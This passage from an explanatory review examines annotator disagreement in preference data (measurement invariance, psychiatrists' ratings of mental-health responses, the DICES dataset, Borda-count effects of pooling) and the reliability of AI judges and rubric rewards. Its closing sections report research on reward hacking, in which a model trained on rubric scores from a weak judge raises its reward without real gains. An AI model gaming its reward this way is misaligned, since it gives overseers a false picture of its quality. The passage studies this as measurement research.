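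If annotators mostly agree on the last question, the developer should reword the original one. If they still disagree, the difference is real, and offering users different styles may make sense.

### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Psychometricians say that a question has measurement invariance if a person's group makes no difference to the answer once the latent trait is held constant. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives Meredith's formal definition from 1993:

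$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Here $X$ is the answer, $\xi$ is the latent trait, $g$ is the group and $F$ is the distribution of answers. When annotators rate responses, $\xi$ is the response's quality and $g$ is the annotator's group. Equally good responses should then get the same distribution of ratings from nurses as from programmers.

Differential item functioning occurs when a particular question lacks this property. For example, pupils who have never seen cricket may do worse on a mathematics problem about cricket scores than equally able pupils who have. Detecting this requires comparing pupils of equal ability, because a difference in average scores may only mean that one group is better at mathematics.

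A simple model shows how groups can differ:

$$X = \nu_g + \lambda_g\,\xi + \varepsilon$$

The intercept $\nu_g$ is the group's general level of rating, the loading $\lambda_g$ is how strongly its ratings rise with quality, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. A weaker property, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. If two groups differ only in $\nu_g$, one rates more harshly than the other. Adding a constant to one group's ratings corrects this difference, and it cancels out when annotators choose between responses. If the loadings differ, no constant can make the ratings comparable.

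### How a test for differential functioning works

Applied to annotators, the test has six steps:

1. Choose the groups in advance, for example by profession or country, and record who gives each label.
2. Have people from every group rate the same responses on several related questions, such as accuracy, clarity and helpfulness.
3. Use the questions that are not under suspicion to estimate the quality of each response and the general severity of each group.
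4. Use those estimates to predict each group's ratings on the suspect question.
5. Compare the predictions with the actual ratings, allowing for chance and for the number of questions tested.
6. Ask people in each group what they took the question to mean, because the statistics cannot explain a gap.

Sachdeva and Boudol do the middle steps with one extra term in the many-facet Rasch model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \mu_{ij} + \tau_k)$$

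The new term $\mu_{ij}$ is positive if annotator $j$ is harsher on question $i$ than their general severity $\alpha_j$ predicts. A developer who wants to compare groups can let $j$ stand for a group. Suppose that two groups answer yes-or-no questions about responses with a quality of 1 logit, that all the questions are equally hard, and that group 2 is 0.5 logits harsher in general:

| Question | Group 1 says yes | Group 2 says yes | Gap in logits |
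|---|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | 73% | 62% | 0.5 |
| Is it clear? | 73% | 62% | 0.5 |
| Is it helpful? | 73% | 38% | 1.5 |

Severity explains 0.5 of the gap on helpfulness, so $\mu$ is 1.0 for group 2.

This test can miss the confusion over "helpful". If a dataset has as many blunt responses as warm ones, annotators who want information and annotators who want support may give the same average rating, so $\mu$ is zero for both groups. The developer also has to check what each group's ratings depend on, for instance by predicting "helpful" from separate ratings of informativeness and supportiveness. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.1 in one group and 0.1 and 0.8 in the other, the groups' ratings depend on different qualities. But the groups could still understand the question the same way and have different priorities, which is why the last step matters.

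Asking the same person again does not help detect this problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as informative will give the same label every time. In the earlier table of populations that produce a 70% majority, such annotators would look like people with firm preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore list different data requirements for it, namely annotator identities and several questions about each construct. A dataset with one anonymous overall choice per pair has neither.

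Few researchers have tested annotators in this way. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) used a related method, multi-group factor analysis, on people who rated several aspects of hate speech. It rejected strict invariance between older and younger annotators and between annotators with different personalities. The researchers acknowledge that this does not show how the groups' beliefs about hate speech differ. Strict invariance also requires random error to be equal across groups, so part of the result could come from one group answering less consistently.

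### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The most detailed recent study of expert disagreement comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues wrote 90 prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. Four language models answered each prompt, producing 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the rating scales for 90 minutes, then independently rated every response on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

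| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
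| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The intraclass correlations, which describe the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings, are all below 0.40, a level commonly considered poor. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raises the correlations to between 0.223 and 0.556. Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where ratings differed from their average by 0.598 and 0.566 points, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

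In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold response as a failure. C stressed cultural context. C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

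Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagree for principled reasons, that more calibration would not resolve the disagreement, and that an average of their three ratings does not represent any of their judgements.

### How far the disagreement is principled

The evidence is strongest for boundaries, where C gave a 2 to 92% of the responses, including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4. Harshness alone doesn't explain this, because C's average was 1.69 points below A's on boundaries but only 0.55 points below across all eight factors, and it was higher than A's on both harm factors. A test for differential functioning is designed to detect this pattern.

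The scale may have caused part of the disagreement. Its description of a 2 for boundaries combines a missing disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so a response with only one of these faults has no obvious score. A 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role, and C may have applied that requirement more literally than A. Asking about the disclaimer and overstepping separately might have removed much of the disagreement, but the psychiatrists could still have differed in principle over whether every response needs a disclaimer.

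Alpha can be negative just because some annotators score more severely than others. If three annotators gave every response a 2, a 3 and a 4 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5, even though their scores never moved in opposite directions. The negative alpha is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. The intraclass correlation for boundaries also counts against that interpretation, because it is positive and would be negative if the psychiatrists tended to reverse each other's order. Based on the published averages and coefficients, differences in severity account for roughly 70% of the variance in the boundaries ratings. Without them, the intraclass correlation would rise from 0.087 to about 0.3, which is still low.

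Jafari and colleagues also say C saw the responses as more harmful and less adequate than the others did, and take this as a sign of a coherent outlook. But a 5 on the harm scales means no harm, so C rated the responses as less harmful than the others did. Unless C read those scales backwards, the ratings do not fit that description.

There was only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so the effect of clinical philosophy can't be separated from that of personal habit. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so some of the disagreement may come from each psychiatrist's own inconsistency. People asked to explain their ratings afterwards may also rationalise them. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their framework before they start. With ten or more psychiatrists per framework, researchers could then test whether the stated framework predicts the ratings.

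A narrow spread of quality would also lower the coefficients. Of the 24 averages in the table, 22 are above 3.5, which suggests that few responses were bad. If the standard deviation of true quality had been twice as large and the psychiatrists had disagreed by the same number of points, the coefficients would have been 0.28 to 0.63 instead of 0.087 to 0.295. A narrow spread would not explain the gap of almost two points between A and C on boundaries, but it could account for much of the low reliability elsewhere.

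The finding about suicide needs a smaller qualification. Responses about hallucinations divided the psychiatrists slightly more (0.602). The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256), but the two categories come from opposite ends of a ranked list, and comparing such categories tends to exaggerate differences.

### Averaging and the Borda count

The usual response to disagreement is to pool the labels and train one reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell analyzed the effects of pooling. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, their mood, and how they read the instructions.

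They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others:

$$BC(a) = \text{average over responses } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Suppose 60% of annotators want information and rank a blunt response first, a balanced one second and a gushing one third. The other 40% want support but dislike gushing, so they rank the balanced response first, the gushing one second and the blunt one third.

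| Response | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to balanced | Preferred to gushing | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Gushing | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the balanced response first, although a majority prefers the blunt one to each alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of the Borda count. The balanced response may be a sensible compromise, but its first place depends on including the gushing response, which nobody ranks first. If the developer drops the gushing response, the blunt one wins 60–40.

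Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely ranked the balanced response last, its count would fall to 40% and the blunt response would win.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions assistant learns from its users whether to mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users have high incomes and find this slightly annoying, most labels go against mentioning the grants. If a mention is worth −1 point to each of these users and 10 points to each of the others, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the reward model still learns to leave the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. The learned ranking matches average benefit when hidden context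 adds the same kind of independent variation to every response. They also caution that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a minority with extreme preferences determine the result.

### Learning a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In one version, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$:

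$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, so this is Thurstone's equation with a separate standard deviation for each response and no correlation.

They tested it on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The researchers pooled the labels without giving the model any indication of which question each one answered. The text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the pooled labels. A second version of the model gave lower figures (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), and the figure was again lowest for the pooled labels.

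The range also helped reduce the preference for harmful responses. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled labels preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. The second version did so 13% of the time when the researchers ranked responses by the bottom of their range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The benefit came from this cautious ranking, since the same model preferred the harmful response 32% of the time when the researchers ranked responses by the average.

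A wide range does not show why people disagree. With anonymous single labels, a response may get one simply because annotators guessed.

### Modelling groups separately

A developer who knows who gave each label can use a model to look for groups of annotators who judge alike. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (2026), Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues had ten people label the same 3,000 social media comments on immigration as racist or not. One person called 379 comments racist and another called 1,575 racist, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389.

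The model assigns each annotator to one group and estimates their threshold for calling a comment racist. It also gives each comment a separate score for each group. This distinguishes annotators who are stricter from those who have a different idea of racism. The model identified two groups, whose scores for the comments correlated at 0.60, so the groups ranked the comments in related but clearly different ways. Ten annotators are too few to show that the same groups exist in a wider population, and the model does not show whether the groups have different values or different definitions of racism.

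A model can predict a population's overall preferences correctly and still be wrong about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that 50% of people overall prefer A.

Dividing annotators into smaller groups leaves less data for each group. If 1,000 annotators are evenly split between two answers, the standard error of each answer's share is 1.6 percentage points. If the developer divides them into 40 groups by age, gender and religion, each group has about 25 people and the standard error for an even split is 10 points.

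### DICES and safety ratings

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to study such differences in judgements of safety. For its most balanced part, they recruited 123 Americans across age and ethnic groups to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each person answered 16 safety questions about every conversation. The researchers removed 19 people for signs of poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left ratings from 104 people for each conversation.

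The majority rating from these annotators differed from a safety expert's rating on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. This imbalance suggests that the experts, who also write the company's rating guidelines, had a stricter standard or a different idea of "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from annotator error and poor task design.

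Demographic groups explain less of the disagreement between annotators than one might expect. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, reanalysed the DICES questions about unfair bias and found that most conversations did not divide annotators into opposing camps. They measured how much each group accounted for the divisions that existed, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the 350 conversations, only the figures for Asian and African American annotators were statistically significant, and their sizes were 0.066 and 0.043. The meaning of the sign is unclear because the paper's formula and explanation contradict each other on it. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found little gain in precision beyond about 20 annotators per item, far fewer than DICES has.

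Annotators can disagree even when demographic effects are small, because demographics may be a poor proxy for what divides them. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do. Its own analysis still finds that culture matters in general datasets such as PRISM.

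### Comparisons between countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country, so one reward model per country would still average over large differences.

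Ordinary preference datasets may miss these differences because the responses annotators compare are too similar. In the study, four responses sampled from a typical model included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model for diverse values raised this to 60%. If both responses in a pair are secular, religious and secular annotators may well choose the same one. Agreement between groups is therefore weak evidence that they share values, unless the responses differ on the values that might divide the groups.

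The same team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, which could help researchers see how annotators read the question. Researchers need this evidence when they compare countries, because people who answer in different languages may be answering slightly different questions.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multi-country benchmark, separates the question of whether a response is safe from whether it is culturally appropriate, since a harmless response can still break a religious taboo. Agreement was highest in Bangladesh and Singapore, at 0.91 or above, but that alone does not show that splitting the question helped. When annotators marked a response as acceptable, the researchers automatically filled in missing severity ratings, which may have raised agreement on severity.

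*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoids preference labels by turning answers from an international values survey into about 500,000 artificial preferences for 20 countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on these preferences better represented their national values. The survey can have the same measurement problem as preference labels, because its questions also need to mean the same thing in every country.

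### Whether to treat disagreement as information

The case for keeping disagreement is that averaging labels permanently erases it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing each annotator's labels and notes that, with pooled labels, a model earns the same reward for a decisive answer whether the question is settled or contested. HelpSteer2 originally included only average scores, and the individual ratings were added later. Jafari and colleagues suggest using strong disagreement to flag responses for human review, which is useful even if the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

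Disagreement can also come from guessing, carelessness or a badly worded question, which is an argument against modeling each group separately. Building a separate reward model for every group that reads "helpful" differently preserves a flaw in the questionnaire. Separate models are also unsuitable for factual questions, because if a group shares a misconception about a medicine, its model could repeat it.

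Keeping each annotator's labels takes little effort and lets a developer investigate later why groups disagree. Training on the disagreement is harder to justify until the developer has reworded the question and had some annotators answer it twice. Any disagreement that remains after those checks is more likely to reflect real differences between the groups.

Some of those differences still need a single decision. A mental health chatbot either reminds users that it is an AI or does not, and if it serves the general public, its developer cannot know whether the next user would agree with psychiatrist A or C. Recording both views shows the conflict, but someone with the authority to decide, in Coyne's sense, still has to choose.

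## Using AI judges and written rubrics in place of human annotators

Recruiting human annotators and rechecking their work is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model judge responses instead. The developer gives this AI judge a prompt, one or two responses and instructions, and the judge returns a rating or a choice. The developer can train a reward model on these labels as if people had supplied them, or use the judge's scores directly as rewards during reinforcement learning.

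Human labels still matter because developers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its labels with people's. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) points out that human labels are an imperfect criterion, so higher agreement with them need not mean that the AI's labels are closer to the truth.

### Consistent but wrong

A model set to always choose its most probable output will nearly always give the same input the same label, even if that label is bad. Consistent labels across repeated runs are therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

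*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) tested two small AI judges that run on local hardware. Each judge scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each, using the same written criteria. Nine people also scored every response.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
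| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was further from the human scores. Random error can't explain the low correlations, because the average human score had a reliability of 0.996 and each judge gave nearly the same scores when repeated. Correcting for attenuation would therefore change almost nothing. The judges' scores also correlated more with each other (0.53) than with the human scores, so a developer who used one judge to validate the other would have overestimated how well both matched people.

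The gap may not be the same size for stronger judges. The responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which writes far worse than the models developers now train. Judging accuracy also depended heavily on the subject, and Llama's scores correlated with people's at 0.59 for factual questions but 0.03 for mathematics. The nine people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high for independent ratings of text.

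### Why more runs are not enough

Running one AI judge repeatedly, like collecting repeat ratings from one annotator, reveals only the error that changes between runs. If the wording of the instructions makes the judge score a response too low, every run will contain the same error.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial from November 2026, shows the consequences with simulated data. Three imaginary models rate 120 short texts with four wordings of the same instructions, five times each. These are the variance components that affect the ranking of the texts:

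| Source | Variance | Stays the same when one model and wording are repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between texts | 1.089 | Yes |
| Wordings rank texts differently | 0.052 | Yes |
| Models rank texts differently | 0.154 | Yes |
| Particular combinations of model and wording rank texts differently | 0.072 | Yes |
| Runs differ | 0.108 | No |

If a developer wants to know only whether the same model and wording would repeat their ratings, the first four rows count as true score, and reliability is 1.367/1.475 = 0.93. Only the first row counts if the developer wants a ranking that other suitable models and wordings would reproduce, and reliability is then 1.089/1.475 = 0.74. Five runs of the same model and wording raise this to 0.78, and no number of runs could raise it above 0.80. One run from each of three models gives 0.87 with fewer calls.

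The simulation also gave every model a bias towards long texts. The average rating across all models and wordings correlated with the simulated human ratings at 0.88 and met the usual standards for agreement. But each standard deviation of extra length still raised the average rating by 0.23 points relative to the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5.

Real data also suggest that the choice of judge matters. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI judges rated 141 responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. These shares are imprecise because there were only three judges.

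Messing also compared AI judges with human votes on 4,676 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. Averaging across three judges and five prompt wordings raised agreement with the voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated responses, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose between them. Judging more responses does not solve the problem of relying on one judge. With 2,000 pairs, a nominal 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained the average of all 15 judge and wording combinations only 78% of the time.

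### Severity and changes between versions

AI judges that rank work about equally well can still differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, registered hypotheses in advance and had each of 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, but the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below.

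Trained human raters differed much less than the AI judges. On four sets of English essays, two human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale. Eleven judges will usually span a wider range than two people, but Sunkavalli allowed for this by comparing standard deviations. The judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

A judge's severity cancels out in comparisons, so it matters less for training on preferences than for marking examinations. It matters more when a developer uses the scores themselves and replaces the judge partway through a project. All five version changes in the audit shifted severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, which a developer could mistake for a fall in quality.

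Sunkavalli also found that rescoring the same 20 essays after an update would usually detect four of the five shifts, though detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. Correcting each judge's scores by its average error on 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about particular essays.

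The audit did not settle whether judges show more halo than people do. The planned comparison suggested they might, but it used different essays and criteria for judges and people. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo, so developers may want to request each score separately.

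### Differences that a constant cannot correct

Sachdeva and Boudol used the many-facet Rasch model to place nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a hate-speech scale that human annotators had set. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how readily each model rated comments as more hateful. All nine did so more readily than the median person. Across a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to do so less readily (a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of capability).

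The differences also depended on the question and the comment:

- The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers predicted, but were generally slower to mark a comment as dehumanising, violent or genocidal.
- Every model gave more hateful ratings than expected to comments about Muslims. Most gave less hateful ratings than expected to comments about gay people.
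- Reversing the order of the questions made four of the less capable models significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to the next rating fell by almost half.

These differences from human ratings are not necessarily mistakes. If the annotators overlooked some hostility towards Muslims, the models' ratings could be more valid than theirs.

AI judges and people may also find different cases difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate many-facet models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and by 17 open-weight language models. The human and AI quality estimates correlated at 0.372. The paper also measured how far the ratings of each aspect of each summary departed from the fitted model's predictions, which it treats as a sign of difficulty. On this measure, the correlation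 between people and AI judges was only 0.145.

That correlation may exaggerate the difference, because a measure of difficulty from eight people is noisy and the researchers did not correct for the way noise weakens correlations. The averages for each quality are more convincing. Judging whether a summary was consistent with its source was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, where "hard" means above the group's own median difficulty. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. A developer with limited human time might therefore spend more of it checking summaries against their sources.

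### When may a model replace annotators?

Agreement statistics do not set a standard for replacing people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. A model may replace annotators if it represents the group about as well as one of its members does. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the developer follows four steps:

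1. Leave out one annotator, and compare that person's labels and the model's with the labels of the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
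4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that the model matches the other annotators better on 18 of 100 items, the person does on 22, and they tie on 60. The model then does at least as well as the person on 78% of items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 82%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model counts as beating the person (p ≈ 0.007) even though it did slightly worse, but with an allowance of 0.1 it does not (p ≈ 0.17). A pass can therefore mean that the model is somewhat worse than a person but that the saving makes up for the difference.

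Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. With suitable prompting, at least one model passed on nine of them. None passed on MT-Bench, the closest of the ten to preference labelling, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots. Newer models might pass.

The test cannot detect a bias that the annotators share. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge does best on the test by always giving the annotators' majority label, or their average rating on a numerical scale. Suppose three annotators judge 70 of 100 pairs correctly but all prefer a confident falsehood in the other 30. A judge that makes the same 30 mistakes ties with every annotator on every pair and passes, while a judge that is right about all 100 pairs scores worse than each annotator on those 30 and fails, even with an allowance of 0.2.

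The test can also give misleading results when ratings are lopsided. On the summary data, Mistral-7B scored highest on the test's measure for comparing judges, although its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.12. When people rated how consistent the summaries were with their sources, they gave the top mark 89% of the time, and Mistral-7B's ratings were similarly lopsided. Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the annotators agree with each other.

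### A rubric as a test with several items

Where a single overall preference resembles a one-item test, a rubric has several criteria that a judge can mark separately, so developers can examine it in the same way as a longer test. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common way to turn the marks into a reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

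Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the response does it and 0 otherwise. An invented rubric for a question about how much paracetamol an adult can safely take shows how the formula works:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
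| States the correct maximum daily dose | 5 | Yes | No |
| Warns that cold remedies may contain paracetamol too | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains when to get medical help | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends exceeding the maximum dose | −5 | No | No |

Both responses score 10/15 = 0.67, even though B never answers the question, because meeting two lesser criteria makes up for failing an essential one. The developer could raise that criterion's weight or make it a minimum requirement.

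Gaps in a rubric's coverage are harder to fix, because a response loses no points for a false claim that the rubric's author did not foresee. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from their rubrics. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that penalise unwanted content carried 8.6%.

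A rubric criterion's difficulty depends on how many responses meet it. A criterion that every response meets, or that none does, can't help to rank them, whatever its weight. A yes-or-no criterion with weight $w$ that a proportion $p$ of responses meets adds $w^2p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total scores, ignoring its correlations with other criteria. A criterion with a weight of 5 that 99% of responses meet adds 0.25, while one with a weight of 2 that half of them meet adds 1, about four times as much.

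Discrimination is how much more often good responses meet a criterion than poor ones do. If 90% of good responses and 30% of poor ones state the correct dose, the criterion discriminates well. If 80% of both include a disclaimer, a criterion requiring one only adds noise to the ranking. To calculate discrimination, the developer needs a measure of quality from outside the rubric, because a criterion's correlation with the total score shows only whether it fits with the other criteria. Difficulty and discrimination also change during training. For example, once a model adds a disclaimer to every response, that criterion no longer separates its responses.

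The hate-speech questionnaire benefits from a range of difficulties. Its ten questions run from disrespect to calls for genocide, so some distinguish between mild comments and others between extreme ones. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the models used the answer options inconsistently on the most extreme questions, where "strongly agree" was not always harder to reach than "agree". The models still agreed well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha 0.758), so measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. Fewer options, or a yes-or-no choice, might work better.

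### How far experts agree when they apply a rubric

People can disagree even when they use written criteria, as the three psychiatrists did when rating mental-health responses. In Sunkavalli's English data, two trained raters' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the essay set, although the raters were almost equally severe on average. The experts' ratings of the news summaries in Calderon and colleagues' data correlated at 0.74.

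Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading AI models with human graders on individual rubric criteria in medicine and science. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights "met" and "not met" equally. They report that this is within the range of agreement between people on HealthBench and PRBench, two benchmarks with expert-written rubrics. Good AI judges may therefore apply such criteria about as consistently as experts do, but this does not show that the rubrics contain the right criteria.

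### Training on rubric scores

Writing a rubric for every prompt would take experts a long time, so developers often use language models to generate rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model turns a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Errors or omissions in the reference answer can carry over into the reward.

A small training experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used expert-curated criteria for 402 prompts that test how well a model follows instructions. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while the average response length fell by a third. A check with a second judge was inconclusive, so some of the gain may be specific to the judge that supplied the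 rewards.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran a larger test of that possibility. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, which played no part in training, marked the same responses. The researchers then looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and calculated how often the whole panel disagreed, giving more weight to more important criteria:

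| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The most common error, about a third of the total, was marking a multi-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only some of its parts. Questionnaire designers avoid double-barrelled questions for a similar reason. Splitting multi-part criteria might help, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

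A better judge did not solve the problem of coverage. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. One would expect this from a rubric that mostly rewards including things, but the researchers did not test that explanation by retraining the model with a more balanced rubric.

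The judges without a rubric were also language models, and they may penalize long answers more than doctors or patients would. A developer could test this by having clinicians compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and could also check the factual claims against medical sources.
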